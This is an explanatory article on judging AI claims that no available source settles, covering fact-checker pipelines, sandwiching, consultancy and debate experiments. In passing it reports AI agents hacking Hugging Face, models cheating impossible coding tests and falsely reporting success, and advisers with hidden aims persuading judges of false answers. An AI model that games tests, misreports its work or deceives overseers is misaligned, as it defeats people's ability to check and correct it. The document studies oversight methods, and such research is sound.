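# Oversight of AI claims that the overseer cannot check against any source

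## Claims that are supported, contradicted or neither

AI systems answer questions, summarise documents, write software and report on their own work. The overseer is the person, or sometimes another model, who accepts, rejects or rewards what they produce. Judging a claim is fairly easy when the overseer can look the answer up, but much harder when nothing available to them confirms or refutes it. AI safety researchers have proposed several ways to judge such claims. In some, the overseer questions the system or listens to two systems argue against each other. Others involve comparing a system's answers with one another.

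A made-up passage shows where the hard cases begin:

> The Monday ferry left Varnes at 9:10, twenty minutes late. It carried 412 passengers. The captain blamed fog for the delay.

Suppose an AI system has read this and makes three claims about the ferry:

- It was due to leave at 8:50.
- It carried fewer than 400 passengers.
- It arrived late at its destination.

The passage supports the claim about 8:50. It doesn't mention that time, but the time follows by subtraction from what the passage states. The passage contradicts the claim about passengers, since 412 is not fewer than 400. It neither supports nor contradicts the claim that the ferry arrived late. A ferry that departs twenty minutes late probably arrives late, but nothing in the passage rules out that this one made up the time.

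A source is any text, data or tool against which the overseer can compare a claim. It supports a claim if someone who accepts the source has strong reason to accept the claim, and it contradicts a claim if the two cannot both be true. A claim is unverifiable if no source the overseer has supports or contradicts it. Whether a claim is unverifiable therefore depends on which sources the overseer has at the time. The claim about the late arrival would not be unverifiable for a harbour master, who could check it against the arrivals log.

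Faithfulness to a source is also different from truth. Suppose the crew miscounted and only 396 people were on board. An assistant that reports 412 passengers is then faithful to the passage but wrong, and a claim that there were 396 is true even though the passage contradicts it. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), the report on a fact-checking competition, gives errors in information sources as a reason for checking claims. Yet the competition's labels are based on the opening sections of Wikipedia pages, so "supported" means only that Wikipedia supports the claim.

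### Older names for the open case

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) calls this third class "neutral". Crowd workers saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote one new caption that was definitely true (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as definitely true, a caption about puppies running to catch a stick as possibly true, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as definitely false. When several workers labelled the same pairs, they agreed least about "neutral". On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they reached 0.60 for neutral, 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction.

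Some of that disagreement is probably unavoidable, because the line between "contradicted" and "neither" depends on what the reader assumes. A report that a boat sank in the Pacific contradicts one that a boat sank in the Atlantic only if both concern the same boat. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, had the same problem when their annotators sorted 185,445 claims into "Supported", "Refuted" and "NotEnoughInfo", the last for claims that no amount of information in Wikipedia could settle. One claim was that Shakira is Canadian. Wikipedia describes her as a Colombian singer, which many readers would take as a refutation, but the researchers told annotators to choose "NotEnoughInfo" because a person can hold two citizenships. A strict reader will label more claims "neither" than a reader who fills gaps with common sense.

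Research on summaries shows most clearly that an unsupported claim need not be false. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) uses "extrinsic hallucination" for content in a summary that is not in the document, and "intrinsic hallucination" for content that garbles what the document says. One model, summarising a news article about Zac Goldsmith's campaign to become mayor of London, added that the election was in 2016. The article did not give the year, but the year was right. The same summary invented a politician called Zac Goldwin.

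Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in model-written summaries, meaning claims the source article neither supported nor contradicted, were wrong. The models they tested date from 2020 and are long obsolete. But 73% of the one-sentence summaries written by the BBC's own journalists also contained extrinsic material, which the researchers presumed was factual. How often such claims are true therefore depends heavily on who makes them, and the label "extrinsic" gives no information about that.

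Recent automatic fact-checkers still use the three-way split. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) defines a class of claims whose truth "requires external knowledge", and *JointCQ* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the label "Unverifiable".

### Four reasons why a source is missing

Sometimes a source exists, but someone withholds it from the overseer. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated how AI agents at OpenAI came to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It read the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning they wrote out as they worked, and quoted over a hundred snippets in a private report to OpenAI. For METR's public report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI allowed only thirty raw snippets, to protect its intellectual property, and METR paraphrased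 some of the others. The public cannot compare those paraphrases with the original words.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). The news outlet Semafor compared the total to roughly 10,000 typical novels. METR's team had six days on OpenAI's premises, so it gave most of the reading to other AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis that also needed checking. Spot checks were difficult because both the transcripts and the analysis were hard to interpret. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and the team did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) ask how the investigators could know that their AI was telling them the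 truth about the AI they were studying.

METR believed that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. Nothing here required superhuman understanding, which fits the prediction in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) that the volume of AI output will overwhelm human oversight long before the output exceeds what experts can understand.

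An overseer can also have the source and the time to read it, but lack the expertise to use it. GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled people from outside the relevant field got 34% right after spending over half an hour on average with unrestricted access to the web. People who held or were pursuing a doctorate in the field got 65%. It is almost impossible for the outsiders to verify an AI system's answer to such a question, even though the material that would settle it may be online.

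When a model makes a forecast, the source that could confirm or refute it does not exist yet. If a model predicts that a company's shares will be worth more in a year, no document written today can settle the question, but next year's share price will. Waiting works well when a wrong forecast would do little harm. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses a case where waiting is too dangerous, the prediction that a new AI system is not covertly pursuing goals of its own. Developers could test this by putting the system where it can do serious harm and watching what it does, but the prediction was supposed to make that test unnecessary.

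### What happens when developers train on such verdicts

When an overseer wrongly accepts a claim during training, the model can learn to repeat the mistake. Developers commonly have people rate or compare a model's outputs, then adjust the model to produce more of what the raters preferred. The reward therefore depends on the raters' judgment, which they can base only on what they are able to see.

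A little algebra shows what this does. Suppose the overseer accepts a correct answer with probability *a* and a wrong one with probability *b*, and that a share *p* of the model's answers is correct. The average rate of acceptance, and so the average reward, is

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* = *b* + *p*(*a* − *b*).

The value of becoming more accurate is therefore *a* − *b*. If the overseer can check claims, *a* is near 1 and *b* is near 0, and the model gets more reward by being right more often. If the overseer cannot check, *a* and *b* are close together, and being right more often adds almost no reward. Anything that makes an answer more acceptable whether or not it is right, such as a confident tone or a lot of detail, still increases reward. And if some kind of wrong answer is more convincing than the truth, *b* exceeds *a* for that kind and training pushes the model towards it.

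Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, also point out that training on reviewers' feedback can leave only the errors that reviewers miss. Suppose a model makes a hundred kinds of error and reviewers can recognise ninety of them. Training on their feedback might remove all ninety. The model would then be much better, but a clean review would no longer be evidence that an output is free of errors, because reviewers would miss every kind that remained. The researchers worry most about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what a body of experiments implies about the safety of a new model.

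This argument is about where training leads, and direct evidence for it is hard to find because errors that every reviewer misses don't get counted. The figures Bowkis and colleagues cite come from a setting that is easier to check. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Testers could count these cases because they knew beforehand that the tasks had no solution.

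### Experiments that withhold the answer

Scalable oversight means methods meant to let a weaker overseer supervise a system that knows more or can do more. The term's emphasis has shifted. Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 for the problem of making good use of limited human oversight, as Bodkin and colleagues recount. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used it for supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. METR's unread transcripts are a problem in the 2016 sense, and the GPQA questions are one in the 2022 sense.

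If nobody can check a claim, nobody can check whether an oversight method judged it correctly. Experimenters therefore test these methods on questions whose correct answers (the ground truth) they know but withhold from the judge, so that they can count how often the judge is right. The judge is the human or model that gives the verdict, standing in for the overseer. In some experiments, the AI advisers can read a text that the judge cannot see. In others, everyone sees the same material, but the judge understands less of it.

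The best-known version of this design is "sandwiching", which Ajeya Cotra, later one of METR's investigators in the Hugging Face case, proposed in 2021. The name refers to the model's ability, which lies between that of non-experts, who cannot do the task reliably or tell when the model has done it well, and that of experts, who can. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model by any technique they like, but without help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. Once the non-experts are convinced that they have succeeded, they stop, and the experts examine the result and compare it with what the model does under the experts' own careful supervision.

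Bowman and colleagues illustrate the idea with medical advice. They ask whether a group of people with no medical training could get a language model to give only appropriate advice, without consulting clinicians or the medical literature. The model has learned from a great deal of sound research and a great deal of unreliable material, and the group has to tell the two apart. Clinicians would evaluate the outcome at the end.

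Experts are expensive, so many studies replace them with a set of questions that comes with an answer key, as Bowman and colleagues did in their first experiment. An answer key shows whether the judge was right, but it gives a poorer idea of how well the model could have done under expert supervision. GPQA is one such question set, and *Safetywashing* (2024) quotes its creators' hope that its difficulty "should enable realistic scalable oversight experiments". Other studies still use separate expert evaluators. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the non-expert is a user who describes a piece of software in ordinary language and cannot reliably check what the model builds. An expert who takes no part in producing the result evaluates it.

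All of these studies assume that a method that works when somebody knows the answer will also work when nobody does. Bowman and colleagues explicitly aim for a technique that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt, without expert feedback, across many tasks and with increasingly capable models. The argument for this assumption is that if the same procedure helps judges of quite different ability in several unrelated subjects, there is no obvious reason for it to fail when a model overtakes the best human expert.

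A sandwiching experiment can register only the errors that an expert or an answer key can recognise. Bowkis and colleagues expect advanced systems to make mistakes unlike human ones and to offer arguments that no human can follow, and a method's score against human experts is little evidence of how it would handle these. Some errors provably escape every method unless the overseer already knows some truths and falsehoods. Experimenters can also make a method look better than it is if they try five techniques and keep the one that agrees best with the ground truth, which the overseer of an unverifiable claim would not have. Failures in these experiments are therefore easier to interpret than successes. If a technique leaves judges misled when the experimenter knows the answer, there is little reason to trust it when nobody does.

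## How source-based checkers treat claims that no source settles

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) sets out the sequence that most automatic fact-checkers for long answers follow. One language model splits each sentence of the answer into single claims. A search system then looks for passages about each claim on the web or in a collection such as Wikipedia. A second model, the judge, compares the claim with those passages and gives a verdict. Finally, a program combines the verdicts into an overall judgement of the answer.

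The sentence "The ferry left Varnes twenty minutes late and arrived late" contains two claims. The passage about the ferry supports the claim about the departure but doesn't settle whether the ferry arrived late, so the claim about the arrival should get the verdict that many checkers call "not enough information". But if the search failed to return the passage, the claim about the departure would get that verdict too.

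Some claims never get a verdict. According to *Stick to What You Know* (2026), an early method for splitting biographies into claims often extracts claims that no external source could verify when it is applied to general-purpose answers. A later method, VeriScore, tells the model to extract only self-contained claims that a source could settle. Any other claims in the answer go unchecked, and the score does not reflect them.

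### How evidence gets lost on the way to a verdict

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, followed the evidence for 293 claims from the search to the final verdict. The claims came from FEVER, its successor FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated. For each claim, a search retrieved up to eight passages, a small language model judged the claim from them, and a program tested the verdict against a few rules.

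The researchers first made the search easy by using tiny collections that held only evidence chosen by human annotators. The judge received a complete set of evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had such evidence. The system still answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted, and the judge had complete evidence for 33 of them. The judge declined to decide 15 of those 33 claims. It decided the other 18, but the program's rules overturned its verdicts.

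One of the 18 was the claim that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions to the country. The judge reasoned correctly that a passage refuted this, but then gave the verdict "supported". The program found no passage marked as supporting the claim and changed the verdict to "not enough information". Another rule triggered an extra check on claims about what somebody had said. It also applied to "35% of revenue goes to states" because it matched "states" as a verb.

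When the judge declined to decide, it often seemed to require stricter proof than the annotators did. For example, it did not count a film's description as science fiction as proof that the film was not horror. This is the same kind of disagreement as the one over whether Shakira could be Canadian.

Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points when the researchers repeated the test with all of Wikipedia, or with a large archive of web pages for each AVeriTeC claim. The table counts all errors on claims for which the annotators had found evidence, including wrong verdicts of "supported" and "refuted".

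| What happened to the evidence | Tiny collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| It was not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| It was there, but the search missed it | 0 | 28 |
| The search found it, but the system dropped it before judging | 2 | 3 |
| The judge had it, and the verdict was still wrong | 56 | 20 |
| The system failed to complete the task | 4 | 2 |
| Total errors | 62 | 90 |

For the AVeriTeC claims, the second column records only whether the pages the annotators cited were available and reached the judge. Other pages might have settled some of those claims. Still, a better search could not have fixed the 56 errors in the first column. Where evidence did not reach the judge, improving the judge could not have made up for it.

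### When there really is no evidence

A claim that no source settles is easiest to recognise when the search returns nothing relevant. Annotators had labelled 65 of Pavlíček and colleagues' Wikipedia claims "not enough information". The system labelled 49 of these correctly when it searched the tiny collections, most of which held nothing on the subject, but only 14 when it searched the whole of Wikipedia. Nearly all its errors in the Wikipedia search were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted". The researchers did not check whether Wikipedia justified any of those verdicts, so some of the annotators' labels may be wrong.

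Part of the problem may be how developers train checkers. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, trained small models on examples in which "not enough information" always came with a placeholder instead of a passage. The models scored perfectly on further placeholders. But when the researchers tested one on 54 scientific claims paired with passages that were on topic but settled nothing, it never answered "not enough information" and mostly answered "supported", because it had learned to detect a missing passage. Training on several kinds of insufficient evidence raised its success rate on these claims to about 92%.

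Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave language-model judges 300 claims with passages written for other claims. A model with 9 billion parameters still reached a definite verdict on 43 of them, and one with 27 billion did so on 21. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. Its passages included an answer about an unrelated news story, which named "A prank website called React 365". In a version of the test where one model audits quotations that others propose, the auditor accepted this quotation as refuting the claim.

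Some of the borrowed passages may have been informative by chance, since most of the definite verdicts matched the annotators' labels. The larger model's caution was not clearly an advantage either. When the judges had the right evidence, the larger model was correct on 156 claims and the smaller model on 186, mainly because the larger model declined to decide far more often. It was more reluctant to decide with both kinds of evidence, rather than better at telling the right evidence from borrowed passages.

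AVeriTeC has a fourth label for claims with substantial evidence on both sides. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four models the annotators' evidence, so search could not cause errors. On 35 claims with insufficient evidence, the models answered "supported" or "refuted" 9% to 29% of the time. On 150 claims with conflicting evidence, they did so 21% to 48% of the time, although Xu had instructed them not to reduce a conflict to one side. With neutral instructions, the rate for conflicting evidence was around 60% for every model.

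The models often chose a side even when they had identified evidence for the other. In a further test, Xu had each model list the evidence for and against a claim, then give a verdict with that list in view. GPT-5.6 Terra chose a side on 27 of the conflicting claims, and in 18 of those cases it had listed evidence for the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 chose a side on 33 and had listed opposing evidence in 23. It is less clear how many of these verdicts were unreasonable, because when two people relabelled 20 of the claims, there was no claim that both considered a conflict that should stay unresolved.

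### When a checker treats missing support as an error

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) examines the opposite mistake, treating true answers as hallucinations. Many benchmarks label a model's answer by comparing it with a short reference answer. If the model answers correctly and adds a true detail that the reference does not support, a strict comparison counts the whole answer as a hallucination.

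The researchers collected answers to 300 questions from each of three models, 900 in all. A human annotator, who could consult outside sources, accepted 499 of them as factually correct. Seven language models then judged the same answers under two prompts. The first asked whether the answer was faithful to the reference. The second, which distinguished missing information from contradicted information, asked whether the answer was correct.

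GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model since superseded, wrongly flagged 381 of the 499 correct answers under the first prompt and 76 under the second. With the second prompt it missed 47 real errors instead of 4, but its overall agreement with the annotator rose sharply. Claude Opus 4.7 interpreted the first prompt more leniently, and its false alarms fell much less, from 84 to 54. The extra material in answers seems to be the main cause of the false alarms, since removing it reduced the share of correct answers flagged under the first prompt from 53% to 23%.

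Some developers now instruct the judge to separate claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that it doesn't settle. The prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026), a project in which a language model writes an encyclopedia from what it learned in training, allows "refuted" only when the evidence contains a statement incompatible with the claim. If the evidence does not mention the subject, the verdict must be "insufficient".

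Checkers given the same claims and evidence disagree about which claims lack support. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search tool, ran two checkers on 2,000 claims. MiniCheck, a model trained to check claims against evidence, labeled 28.8% unsupported, and a general-purpose language model labeled 11.0% unsupported. Only 8.7% of the claims received that label from both.

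### Flag, pass, abstain or send on

Developers of a source-based checker have to decide what to do with claims that its sources don't settle. Suppose an AI system's answer contains 100 claims. The sources support 60, all of them true, and contradict 10, all of them false. They don't settle the other 30, of which 20 are true and 10 are false. Even a checker that sorts all 100 claims correctly into these three groups cannot tell which of the 30 are false.

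| Policy for the 30 open claims | Claims flagged | False claims caught, out of 20 | True claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag them | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Pass them | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Abstain | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Send them to a second method that flags 8 of the 10 false claims and 4 of the 20 true ones | 22 | 18 | 4 |

Flagging all 30 unsettled claims catches every false claim, but half of the 40 flags are wrong. Passing all 30 raises no false alarms but misses half of the 20 false claims. Abstaining produces the same flags as passing but also identifies the 30 claims that still need checking, which helps only if somebody can check them.

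Whether to flag or pass the open claims depends on how the harm of a miss compares with the harm of a false alarm. Flagging them prevents 10 misses and causes 20 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a miss does more than twice the harm of a false alarm. In general, if a share *q* of the open claims is false, a miss must do more than (1 − *q*)/*q* times the harm of a false alarm. In the model-written summaries that Maynez and colleagues studied, *q* was over 0.9, so flagging would be worthwhile even if a miss did only a ninth of the harm. If most open claims are true, as with the BBC journalists' additions, nearly every flag would be a false alarm. A checker cannot work out *q* from the sources, because they leave these claims open.

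Some checkers adopt one of these policies simply by how they count claims. The pipeline in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* has only two verdicts, "supported" and "not supported", so it groups open claims with contradicted ones. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) labels unverifiable claims separately, but counts only those labelled "supported" as supported. *Stick to What You Know* leaves claims labelled "Not known" out of the score. In the example, where 80% of the answer's claims are true, the first two methods would score the answer at 60% and the third at 86% (60 out of 70).

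Sending a claim on can mean searching again. In *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (2026), a model estimates the probability that the evidence at hand supports each claim, and only claims in an uncertain middle band trigger a web search. This helps if the evidence exists and the checker did not have it. If no evidence exists, the second method has to use something other than sources, such as the model's own uncertainty. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) splits the problem accordingly:

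P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true | faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true | unfaithful).

Here "faithful" means faithful to the retrieved text. If every claim that the text does not support counts as unfaithful, the average probability that one of the 100 claims is true is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The method estimates the two conditional probabilities in different ways. The hard one to estimate is the chance that a claim is true when the text does not support it. A second method is useful only if it flags false claims at a higher rate than true ones, as in the table, where the rates are 80% and 20%. If the rates were equal, the checker would do no better than picking open claims at random.

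### What an abstention means

In *CLAIMGATE*, Forcha, Kaje Kusumadhara and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that abstains by default. It listens to a conversation, such as one between a driver and a police officer, and checks claims about the law. A language model restates each claim, quotes one of the rules that a search returned, and judges whether the two match. A program turns that judgement into "supported", "contradicted" or "not covered". If the model cites no rule, the verdict is always "not covered".

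The researchers tested the system on 141 claims they had written about traffic stops. A serious error meant calling a supported claim contradicted, or the reverse. The language model made 20 serious errors without access to the rules and 13 when it had the rules but gave the verdict directly. The full system made 5, but it gave a definite verdict on fewer claims (72% instead of 77%) and caught fewer of the 59 contradicted claims (39 instead of 45).

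The system answered "not covered" 39 times. In 16 of these cases, no legal rule in its collection settled the claim. In another 16, a rule contradicted the claim, so an abstention was as likely to involve a contradicted claim as an unsettled one. In the remaining 7, a rule supported the claim. Failed searches accounted for 13 of the 23 mistaken abstentions.

Forcha and colleagues warn that users must not take "not covered" to mean "false". When no available source settles a claim, a source-based checker can correctly report only that it found no support. Finding out whether the claim is true requires a new source or a method that does not depend on one.

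## One AI adviser and a judge who cannot check it

When no source settles a claim, the overseer can still question the system that made it. Researchers study this with a protocol called consultancy. Suppose a judge has to decide whether the ferry from Varnes arrived late, and an AI adviser has read the arrivals log but the judge has not. A session goes like this:

1. The judge and the adviser receive a question with two possible answers, one right and one wrong.
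2. The adviser argues for one of the answers.
3. The judge asks questions and the adviser replies, usually for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The judge picks an answer or says how probable each one is, and the experimenter compares the verdict with the ground truth.

The adviser's task is to convince the judge, so a persuasive argument is not in itself a sign that the answer is right.

### Who decides which answer the adviser defends

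In the original version of consultancy, the experimenter assigns the answer at random, so the adviser defends the wrong one half the time. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran every question twice, assigning the adviser a different answer each time. They meant this to simulate a worst case of training on human feedback, in which people cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses its own answer, as an ordinary AI assistant does.

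In double consultancy, two copies of the adviser argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments, and the judge reads both. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, tried this with questions about short stories that the judge could not read. Their judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo they trained for the job, partly because the original was too inclined to agree with whoever was advising it. The judge was right 68% of the time when it heard one adviser arguing for a randomly assigned answer, and 75% of the time with double consultancy. Arnesen and colleagues also had the judge assess the two arguments in separate sessions and averaged the verdicts, which gave 72%.

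Averaging helps when the judge tends to believe every adviser. Suppose the judge gives "late" an 80% chance after hearing the case for it, and "on time" a 70% chance after hearing the case for that. The judge believed both advisers, but the case for "late" had the stronger effect, so the probability of "late" averages 55% (the mean of 80% and 30%). The further rise to 75% suggests that the judge also benefited from comparing the arguments side by side. Debate, where the advisers can reply to each other, did only slightly better, at 77%.

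### Why the version decides the result

Take a judge who agrees with the adviser 90% of the time when the adviser is right and 70% of the time when it is wrong. If there are only two answers, a judge who rejects a wrong answer has picked the right one. As before, let *a* and *b* be the probabilities that the judge accepts a right and a wrong answer, and *p* the share of the adviser's answers that are right. The judge's accuracy is then

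*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*).

| How often the adviser is right | The judge's accuracy | Accuracy of always agreeing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 50% | +10 points |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 90% | 84% | 90% | −6 points |

The judge is equally good at telling right advice from wrong in all three rows. It does ten points better than always deferring when the adviser's side is assigned at random, but when the adviser is right 90% of the time, the judge would do better to always agree with it. The judge beats deference only when it rejects more wrong answers than right ones. As advisers become more accurate, there are fewer wrong answers to catch and more right ones to reject by mistake.

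### The case for letting the adviser choose

Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argues that assigned consultancy is too weak a baseline. Researchers often compare debate with it to show that debate works, but a method that beats an adviser who is wrong half the time may still be worse than letting the adviser choose. Roger proposes training an adviser that picks an answer and justifies it. A non-expert judge estimates how likely the answer is to be correct, and that probability is the adviser's reward. After training, people adopt the answer the adviser picks.

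Open consultancy can work even with an adviser that has hidden aims if true answers are easier to defend than false ones, because the adviser then earns the most reward by choosing the true answer. In one of Roger's examples, true answers are only slightly more convincing on average, and how convincing any particular argument is depends largely on luck. If the average advantage of true answers is a fifth of the standard deviation of each argument's convincingness, a judge who compares one argument for each answer, as in a debate, picks the true answer only about 56% of the time. But an adviser that cannot predict the luck does best by choosing the true answer every time, so open consultancy is always right.

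The example assumes that an argument is equally convincing whether or not the judge sees the opposing one, which Roger calls somewhat unrealistic. One researcher objected in the comments that he could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A non-expert might accept either one after reading it alone, but would have to choose between them in a debate. Roger agreed that open consultancy would probably do less well than debate with very capable systems, because how arguments interact is often important.

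Open consultancy is also riskier when false answers are as easy to defend as true ones. Assigned consultancy then does no better than chance, but in open consultancy the adviser can get a false answer accepted whenever it chooses to argue for one. Kenton and colleagues found some evidence of this danger with weak AI judges, who were about equally convinced whether the adviser had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. However, their advisers had not received the training that Roger's argument relies on.

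Another researcher, who had run consultancy experiments, defended random assignment as a way to measure what the judge learns. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring, which leaves little room to see whether the questioning helped. This is a good reason to use random assignment to test whether judges can tell right advice from wrong, but it does not show that an overseer does better than by simply trusting the adviser. Some later work has followed Roger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for example, compares debate with a consultancy "not weakened by forced false advocacy".

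### Measuring the adviser's incentive

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose to stop scoring the judge's accuracy. They measure how much better the adviser does by arguing for the truth, and call this the agent score difference:

log(probability the judge gives the true answer after hearing the case for it) − log(probability the judge gives the false answer after hearing the case for that).

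If these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is about 0.29. The score does not depend on how often the adviser is right, so if the judge in the table stated probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the score would be 0.25 in every row. A judge who believes everything scores zero, however accurate the adviser is. This matters because when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was free to choose which answer to argue for, it chose the correct one for more than 90% of a sample of school maths problems. A judge who always believed it would have been right equally often but would have provided no oversight.

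Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 such problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models as advisers. They used a version of the score with a maximum of 2. It was 1.23 when the judge read a single argument without asking questions, but only 0.28 to 0.37 when the judge could question the adviser. Debate scored about 1.4. They concluded that the conversation itself made the judge easier to manipulate. However, only the advisers that faced questions were told that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct, which may account for some of the drop.

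### An early success and a second look at it

Plain questioning had looked promising in 2022, when Bowman and colleagues gave people a chatbot that was often wrong and let them question it however they liked. Some participants answered specialised exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. Others had five minutes to answer each question about a 5,000-word story from the QuALITY dataset. All the questions had four options.

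| | Exam questions | Timed reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Chatbot alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Chatbot alone, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the chatbot | 75% | 77% |

Participants found it useful to ask for individual facts before asking for an answer. On the exam questions, some presented each option as a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation in between, so that the chatbot had no access to its earlier answers. With the stories, they asked for quotations they could look up.

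The results come from only four people per task, because the researchers excluded one person from each group who scored very well without help (84% and 89%). Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so unlike a real overseer, they could learn which tactics worked. Even so, they sometimes accepted false claims that the chatbot made confidently. On the exam questions where the group's combined vote had the highest confidence, it was right 81% of the time.

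Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the conversations and found that participants sent more messages on the exam questions they got wrong, which casts doubt on the value of the questioning. They sent an average of 5.6 messages when they answered incorrectly and 4.5 when they answered correctly. In a replication, the averages were 5.8 and 3.6. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and otherwise deferred to the chatbot.

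A rough calculation shows that this could explain the whole gain. Somebody who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25, or about 57%, which is what people scored alone. If they accept the chatbot's answer instead of guessing, and it is right 57% of the time on those questions, they will score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 75%, which is what people scored with the chatbot.

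The calculation probably overestimates the chatbot's accuracy on the questions that people found hard. The length of the conversations is not conclusive evidence either, since hard questions may have led to more discussion. The explanation fits the reading questions less well, because conversation length was unrelated to accuracy on those questions and the same calculation gives 72% instead of the observed 77%. Those participants could search the story for the chatbot's quotations, so some of their gain may have come from checking them.

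If people mostly deferred to the model, the result is weak evidence about how well people could oversee stronger systems. Combining a person's knowledge with a model's helps only while the person knows things the model does not.

### Questioning an adviser about unfamiliar subjects

Recchia and colleagues therefore chose subjects that few participants would know: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. In their first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions. The adviser was GPT-3.5, which had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers tested it beforehand. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time. They estimated how probable each answer was, questioned the model, and then estimated again. The instructions included the tactics that had seemed to help in the 2022 experiment,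 but participants could not look anything up.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversations to 71% afterwards. The model alone had scored 75%, so participants would have done better to accept its original answers. They correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong. Their overall accuracy implies that they also wrongly answered about 100 questions that the model had got right.

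Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations to see how participants avoided the model's mistakes. In 40 of them, participants got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from its replies to different questions, or did both. In another 20, the model supported the right answer this time. In the remaining 12, the questioning contributed nothing, including four in which participants apparently entered the opposite of what they meant.

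Half the participants also read the model's argument for each answer before they began their questions. Their final accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, and the planned statistical tests showed no overall benefit. But they moved less towards the model's original answer, and in an exploratory analysis they were clearly more accurate when that answer was wrong. Their stated probabilities were somewhat worse overall, because the other participants were more confident in the model and it was usually right.

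Recchia and colleagues also tested whether a good questioner's approach could be reused. They had GPT-3.5 imitate each participant's questioning on 72 new questions. The model could answer 75% of these on its own, and imitating one participant, who had held especially long conversations, raised this to 85%. The researchers think the long exchanges mainly gave the model more opportunity to reason and correct itself. If so, the technique would improve answers from a model that is trying to be helpful, but would not catch one that is deceiving the judge.

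### Research that strengthened wrong beliefs

In the second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and access to the web. They hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants gave their probabilities, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and gave their probabilities again. They then researched the question online for about twenty minutes, without AI, and gave their probabilities a third time. Half the participants also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time.

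Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, about what they would have scored by accepting every answer. When GPT-4 was wrong, they became more confident in its answer after reading it, and more confident still after doing their own research. The same thing happened in a second wave, in which participants earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

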